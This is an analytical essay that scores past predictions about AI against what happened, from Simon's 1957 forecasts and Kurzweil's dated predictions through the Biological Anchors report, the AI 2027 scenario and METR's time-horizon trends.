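In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk's four predictions for the next ten years. Simon and Newell predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories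 in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements".

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten. The date for the theorem prediction depends on what counts as fulfilling it. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a person had thought of the conjecture. The music prediction has no clear outcome because Simon named neither the critics nor a standard. In the same talk, he said a competent judge already found the music of a computer in Illinois aesthetically interesting.

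Conversable Economist quotes only part of the psychology prediction, which leaves it almost empty, because nearly any theory consists of qualitative statements. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full sentence, which ends "about the characteristics of computer programs". With those words it is a real prediction, and it had not come true by 1967, although many psychologists later compared the mind to a computer.

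Simon discussed the chess prediction with Rapaport by email the year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. He evidently cared more about what machines would eventually do than about when they would do it.

His next famous prediction, from 1965, is harder to defend. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". They could do very little of it in 1985, and they still can't do much physical work. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong too.

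In 1970, Life magazine reported Minsky's most quoted prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. He later said the magazine had misquoted him. Writers repeat the prediction because it was so wrong, and forecasts chosen for that reason are a poor sample of anyone's predictions.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

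Programs learned to match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan. But by 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

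Hinton's remark combined a forecast that AI would read medical images better than radiologists with advice to stop training them, and the advice didn't follow from the forecast. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. If medical schools had taken the advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, even if he turns out to be right about the images.

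### Company leaders and their deadlines

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks this as false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure. Amodei, however, said in October 2025 that it was already true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

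He had not said whose code he meant. The prediction clearly failed for the world's programmers as a whole. For Anthropic, the most favorable case, The Next Web gave a figure of "more than 80%" for May 2026, eight months after the later of his two dates. Even if AI wrote 90% of the code, it would not have done 90% of the work, because people still decide what to build and check the results, and AI tends to write longer code.

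Elon Musk wrote in March 2024, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor scores this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". At the start of December 2026, models solve famous problems in mathematics, but METR still finds that they lag behind experts in judgment, so this prediction has almost no chance of coming true in the roughly four weeks that remain.

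In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This describes Amodei's prediction fairly well, at least at his own company, but not Musk's.

The record looks worse in Taylor's list of 12 predictions about 2025, made by company leaders, researchers and anonymous commentators. Taylor scored one as correct, one as partly correct and ten as false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. But Taylor calls the list a convenience sample, and warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot to happen soon.

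Two less famous predictions on the same list did better. One came from Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR estimated 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At 80% success, the best model in early 2026 reached about four hours, so his prediction was right only by the 50% standard.

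Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. The best models reached about one working week in November 2026, and horizons now double about every 110 days. If that continues, they will reach two weeks in early 2027, most of a year earlier than he forecast. Both men started from a measured trend and gave a number, so their forecasts are easy to check.

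### Confident predictions of failure

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became AI's best-known critic with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He pointed out that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, although Simon's deadline was only two years away. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and AI researchers treated his loss as a refutation. Dreyfus insisted that he had only described the programs of 1965.

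Dreyfus was right about that, and also right that Simon's deadline would pass without a computer champion. His deeper argument held up less well. He thought that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, and that a machine that counts through possible moves could not make up for lacking this ability. He may have described human chess correctly, but Deep Blue won without playing that way, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

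Gary Marcus was more clearly wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Taylor quotes Schmidt as saying that year, "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Fourteen months later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and according to Todd it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

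Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast altogether, but events came far closer to Schmidt's view than to his. Schmidt did not define a world-class mathematician, so someone could object that such a person also chooses good questions and builds theories. They could also object that the Millennium problem came two months late. Those objections would make the forecast slightly too broad or a little early, which is a much weaker criticism than Marcus made.

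Marcus did better when he gave a number and a date. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Taylor scores this as correct. The two cases suggest that his skeptical predictions are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Probabilities make such comparisons fairer. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6², or 0.36. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. AI has already solved one, so his score is 0.93², or 0.86. Although the questions differ, McLau's optimistic forecast scored better than Todd's cautious one.

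In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, which also suggests that caution has no general advantage.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has attached dates to more predictions about computers than almost anyone else, and he derives them from a single theory, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) claims that the price-performance and capacity of every information technology follow predictable exponential curves, which wars and recessions do not disturb.

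In Kurzweil's theory, any one type of machine follows an S-curve, but as it nears its limits, researchers have more reason to develop a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. Moore's law is the fifth in this series, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil adds that engineers use each generation of technology to design the next, so the growth rate itself increases. He calls the result doubly exponential growth. In a 2001 essay he wrote that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was by then doubling every year.

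The first part of Kurzweil's prediction has held up well, since computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stopped rising. Recent data contradict the second part, that growth would speed up. Between Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 and its GB300 nine years later, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 37-fold, doubling every 21 months. That is still exponential growth, but it is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, which would have produced a 512-fold increase.

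The software engineer Dan Luu argues that Kurzweil saw acceleration because he repeatedly rounded numbers in its favor. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising by 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence about the maximum human lifespan.

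### Five scores for one forecaster

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) Kurzweil described life in 2009 in detail. He and others have since scored that description:

| Scorer | Predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 | 7% |

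Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. He called another 17 partially correct and three wrong. For the first independent study, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong asked volunteers to grade each prediction from 1 (true) to 5 (false). His table entry combines "true" and "weakly true". Of the grades from his own volunteers, 46% were "false" or "weakly false", compared with 57% from a second group. Luu used a different set of predictions, from a Wikipedia list that also covers other years, and counted four as right.

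The number of predictions changes from 108 to 172 partly because scorers divide the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so the passage scores 50% even though its only bold claim failed.

Vague words allow even larger differences. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people clipped music players to their shirts. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be commonly used, and counted this as true because image sensors used them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) calls such chips a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey that expected them to make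 up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

A generous reading can also turn a prediction into a description of what already exists. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which sounds false unless he meant small devices such as smartphones. But IEEE Spectrum points out that smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale in 2005, so on that reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

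The independent scores have weaknesses too. Armstrong received 531 grades, about three per prediction. One volunteer supplied almost a third of them, but averaging by volunteer instead of by grade made little difference. Commenters on the study also suggested that some volunteers may not have known how far certain technologies had spread. That could explain part of the gap between 42% and 86%, but judging by the examples above, Kurzweil's generous readings probably explain more of it.

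Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same 1999 book, did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements and collected grades from 34 volunteers. Of these grades, 24% were "true" or "weakly true" and about two thirds were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers all agreed on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Kurzweil was particularly wrong about virtual reality.

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. According to Luu, Kurzweil's successes were mostly safer predictions, such as the wider use of cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear. If Luu is right, a higher score would not have been much evidence for Kurzweil's law. Armstrong was kinder about the 2009 predictions overall. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster,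 because even 30% accuracy is far better than chance for claims this specific, but said his self-assessment was very poor.

### Kurzweil's prediction for 2029

Kurzweil's most important prediction is still open. He expects that by 2029 researchers will have reverse-engineered the human brain and used the results to build an AI that can pass as human. He has a $20,000 bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the bet's rules, three judges interview a machine and three people for two hours each, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human.

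Many people found this absurd in 2010, but few would now. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. That doesn't settle the bet, because its two-hour interviews give a skilled judge many more chances to find a mistake. But models have improved greatly since the experiment, and the bet has three years left to run.

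If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about the method, because developers built today's models by training them on enormous amounts of text, not by copying the brain. A strict scorer would give him half the credit. However, he based the date on the growth of computing power, which did make that training possible.

### Larger collections of forecasts

One famous forecaster's record may be mostly luck, so researchers have also scored large collections of predictions. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight reviewers rated these predictions. They judged fewer than half good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright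 attributes the difference to sustained trends in these fields, where falling costs let more people experiment with the technology and improve it further.

That supports extrapolation for computers, at least while Moore's law held. Kahn and Wiener were still badly calibrated. If "very likely" means a 90% probability, about 90 of their 100 innovations should have appeared.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative methods and if they covered a shorter time horizon. Simon's record fits the paper's finding that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

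Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take as often as they underestimated it. Most of the famous AI predictions gave dates that were too early, so they may be unrepresentative. Magazines are more likely to print a forecast of human-level machines in ten years than one of slow, useful progress. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

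For AI in particular, the best-known study is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. When people in the 1960s and people in the 2000s both expect AI in about 20 years, their estimates probably reflect something other than evidence. A date 20 years away is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster won't be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive around their own old age, and found no support for this.

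Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error. The clustering of predictions around 20 years doesn't depend on that column.

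Whether expertise helps remains disputed. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to technical expertise. But Luu found that the accurate forecasters he examined, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subjects in depth, while famous futurists had only superficial knowledge. He chose the accurate forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Simon, Minsky and Hinton were leading experts in AI, and they still made predictions that proved wrong.

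### Karnofsky against Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can forecast so far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tested this objection using predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had made many long-range predictions but had not become famous for being right.

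The consultancy Arb Research collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Karnofsky used those with a horizon of at least 30 years. He left out predictions marked "ambiguous or near miss" when calculating accuracy. The last column below counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's accuracy | Accuracy if those count as wrong |
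|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty. Asimov was right on 10 of his 21 difficult predictions, Clarke on 14 of 24, and Heinlein on only 1 of 17. Asimov correctly wrote in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky concludes that the three together were mediocre but not hopeless, even though their guesses were casual. He thinks careful modern forecasts about AI should do at least as well.

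Luu applied a much stricter standard to people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. He accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in the same way as Kurzweil. For example, Arb had counted as right a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which could hardly turn out false, and a series of questions about computers in sport, which predicted nothing.

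These objections are fair, but the three science fiction writers would still score above the futurists on Luu's list, and Luu agrees that the gap would be large. Clarke scores 40% even under the harshest treatment of near misses. Removing the empty predictions would lower the scores further by an unknown amount. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, which makes the results a poor guide to timing.

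The two also disagree about how to count the grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Karnofsky used the share of all grades, of which 12% were "true". Luu calls that figure meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the grades for each statement and counted it as true only if the average was below 1.5. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022), tried several rules on the same data:

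| Rule for counting a statement as true | Statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median grade of 1 | 6 |
| Average grade below 2 | 8 |
| Most common grade is 1 | 14 |

A few dissenters can shift an average a lot. If eight volunteers choose "true" and two choose "false", the average is 1.8, and the statement fails under Luu's rule. For the statement about cochlear implants, the most common grade was "true" but the average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers disagreed about what "widely used" meant. No method of averaging can fix that kind of disagreement. Kurzweil does badly by every rule, though, so the choice of rule matters less here than the argument about it suggests.

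Karnofsky's optimistic conclusion is harder to accept. Hit rates of 30% to 50% show that thoughtful people can sometimes foresee surprising technologies decades ahead, but not how well anyone can forecast the arrival of human-level AI, which is a single event with a disputed definition. Because the three writers gave no probabilities, nobody can check whether they knew which of their predictions to trust.

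### Late or never

*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects to treating all misses alike. Someone who predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010 was technically wrong if it happened in 2011, but had foreseen far more than someone whose prediction never came true. McLau's Millennium problem was solved nine months after his deadline. Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, briefly came true in 2020. But the cause was a pandemic, so they are weak evidence for his theory.

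If a forecaster's dates are always wrong in the same way, readers can correct them. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, for example, his predictions for 2019 should mostly come true by 2029. If progress instead takes twice as long as he expects, those predictions, which he made in 1999, should come true by 2039. Scorers can test both ideas, but until they do, choosing a correction because it fits the past is another way of reading the predictions generously.

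How much lateness matters depends on how people use the forecast. Ten years may be a small error for someone deciding whether a technology deserves attention, but it can be ruinous for an investor or a medical student. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing rather than faulty technology. Calling his prediction of driverless cars in 2009 "essentially correct" would have been little help to a company that had prepared to sell products for them that year.

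## Forecasting models and scenarios compared with events

When forecasters publish the calculation behind a predicted date, readers can check each assumption against events and find the one that made the forecast wrong, sometimes long before that date.

### The Biological Anchors report

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation called the result informal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, but it became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Specifically, it forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

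Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she looked for comparisons in biology. Her main comparisons assumed a model that performs about as many operations a second as a human brain. She varied how far ahead the model has to plan, from seconds to years, because each round of practice takes more computation when tasks are longer. Other comparisons used the computation that one brain performs while a child grows up, or the total for all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the comparisons and combined them into a single range.

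She then projected effective compute, the computation available to developers adjusted for better methods. Its growth depends on how much developers spend, how much computation they get per dollar and how efficient their methods become.

The date follows from the first two steps. If the requirement is G times the effective compute of the largest existing training run, and effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, developers meet it after log(G)/log(g) years. Cotra's median date was around 2050.

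### The growth rate that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked for the mistake in Cotra's model. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to that model. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

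Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and computation per dollar. They ignored the growing length of training runs, but this made only a modest difference. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow by 30% a year, whereas Crox used Epoch AI's estimate of 200%, or threefold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

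Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long closing it would take at a constant rate. The two middle rows change only the original assumption about algorithmic efficiency.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow by 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year | 4.7 times | 18 years |
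| Efficiency grows threefold a year | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| Epoch AI's figures throughout | 10.7 times | 12 years |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, Cotra's main source. She lowered it because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards transformative AI. But most of the error was already in the study, because it measured progress towards an easy target. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

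The error affected the forecast even more than the table suggests, because Cotra didn't expect spending to keep growing at the same rate. If spending stops growing in 2035, cheaper chips and better methods then raise effective compute only 1.8-fold a year. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers cover the 12 orders of magnitude by 2032, before the slowdown. At 3.6-fold growth, they cover only about eight by 2035 and need until 2049 for the rest.

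### How far to trust the diagnosis

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had also changed a second input. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, though he found this hard to base on data. This judgment lowered the estimated requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², and it mattered at least as much as the new growth rates. The lower requirement alone moved full automation from 2040 to 2032, while the growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Together they gave late 2028, or about 2030 after Crox allowed for a slowdown in computing.

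The threefold figure for efficiency is also in dispute. If efficiency had grown 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's estimates, developers would have covered the 12 orders of magnitude in less than seven years, by about now. But MIRI measured how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model, while Cotra needed to know how much it takes to build the first model of its kind.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that one bad number explains the result. The commenter suggests that if Cotra had estimated efficiency correctly, social pressure might have led her to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. No one can test this directly, but a model with many uncertain inputs allows such adjustments.

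Some early criticisms of Cotra's model have held up well. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He thought the important one was Moore's law, and mentioned the weak basis for algorithmic efficiency almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered efficiency as a single value instead of a range. With a range of 1.3-fold to threefold growth, the wait in the table would have been 13 to 22 years. With the single value, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

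Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected some new kind of AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten counts this against him, because developers have kept improving the same kind of model. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050, through existing methods or new ones, and most forecasters now agree with him about the date. Transformative AI has not arrived, so only Cotra's inputs have been checked against real data, and her date has been compared with newer forecasts.

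### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is far more detailed. Its authors include Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Eli Lifland, who has one of the best records in scored forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland said the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

In the scenario, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026 they automate much of the coding at the leading AI company, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects. A "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027, and AI research then speeds up enough to produce superintelligence before the end of the year. None of its authors had 2027 as a median date, but most thought it was close to the most likely year.

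### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions by their pace, where 100% means that events kept to the scenario's schedule. Behind the overall figure of about 65%, raised to 75% in July 2026, the individual results varied widely:

| Prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
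| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software. The best score was 72% when the scenario appeared, and the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, to 85%. The actual rise was 2.5 points, to 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score was still only 81% at the end of 2025. Comparing scores instead of gains makes the prediction look more accurate, because 74.5% is 88% of the predicted level. Similarly, the valuation was only four months late, but it had been predicted just two months ahead. It therefore took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

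The last row comes from Todd, who ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He bases this partly on the authors' own grading, so his verdict is not fully independent. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, put events about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The scenario was only about six months old then, so a one-month delay means a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than "one month behind" suggests.

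The overall grade also depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Second Thoughts points out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's speedup of software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The rest of the scenario depends on this speedup. The 65% mainly reflected other things, such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had also lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speedup, which was the starting point for the comparison.

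In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a new range of 70% to 90%, after removing some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Focusing on current predictions is reasonable, but the change removed the failed SWE-bench prediction, so readers can't treat the rise from 65% as a measured acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also reported that, as far as they knew, China had not combined its AI projects as the scenario had predicted, and the leading American companies were less secure than it had assumed.

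Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. That was ahead of the scenario's schedule, and it made the weakest item the strongest.

### The disputed timeline model

The authors supported the scenario with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After t months the horizon H is:

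H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, here 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T/α, or 45 months, whatever the value of H₀. A Reddit user who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a most likely arrival date in 2026.

The curve also makes a large disagreement between the forecasters look small. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months was enough. At 2,000 working hours a year, the curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. If each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, the two dates would be 28 months apart instead of eight.

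Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost perfectly, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, well above Jurkovic's own estimate of a 3% to 30% speedup from AI.

The forecasters preferred a second version, which starts from the date when models match the best human experts on a set of AI research tasks. In their write-up, they estimated that date by fitting a curve to past scores. Titotal found that the program never used the curve, because each forecaster had entered a date based on judgment. Lifland said the curve had informed those judgments, but his range extended to January 2031, while the curve's ended in early 2027.

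The widely shared graph of the time-horizon forecast had errors too. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, left out the two oldest models and shortened each successive doubling by 15% instead of 10%. The forecasting model had not produced the line, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. The mistake later affected how the forecast was graded, since by early 2026 the measured 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory but only 0.66 times the pace of the published line.

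*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms, and argued that the problems together did not make the model bad.

Later measurements support the forecast of rapid growth but do not confirm its formula. Starting from April 2025, the curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1.9 hours after one year, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 1.6 hours. METR's measured horizon reached three hours in April 2026, although on a revised set of tasks. A constant doubling time of about 3.4 months would explain this result equally well, so titotal's objection to the shape of the curve still stands.

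### METR's month-long tasks

METR made a simpler forecast in March 2025, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about one hour. It extended its trend and expected that between late 2028 and early 2031, models would complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, they would take 52 months, ending in mid-2029.

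This forecast still looked reasonable early in 2026. The seven-month trend implied a horizon of just over two hours for November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

A year later the gap was much larger. The trend implied about seven hours for November 2026, but the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. A month-long horizon is two doublings beyond that. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even if growth returned to the old rate. Both dates are earlier than the start of METR's range.

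METR's 2025 report also noted a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, based on few models. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of spring 2027. METR relied on the longer record, which usually makes sense with noisy data, but the recent change was real and lasted.

Models may already have passed a one-month horizon on some software tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster traces an error to his assumption that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now estimates that it is about 20 times as long. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a 240-hour horizon on these, which is well over a working month. On typical tasks inside AI companies, he finds horizons a half to a third as long as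 on METR's tasks.

### Learning or guessing again?

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland run, has changed its dates repeatedly. In December 2025 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had put it. The dates have since moved back:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
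|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November change is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

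Readers can judge the revisions because the reasons for them are published. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon starts at two hours and each doubling takes the same time, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about nine months and the faster doubling by another 15. Most of the change therefore came from new measurements, but the rest came from an impression that nobody else can check.

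The later revisions are less reassuring. In the December model, the group had moved the dates back largely because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's report then suggested that AI was helping more than the group had thought likely. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speedup by November had been less than 4%.

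The model may still be less wrong than this suggests. If Anthropic's acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, and the same share of it is due to AI, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold.

Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods before settling on 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure gave a median of February 2027. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use the same data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support for 2027 than it appears. In August Kokotajlo had similarly been reassured when three methods gave him almost the same date. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured what it already believed.

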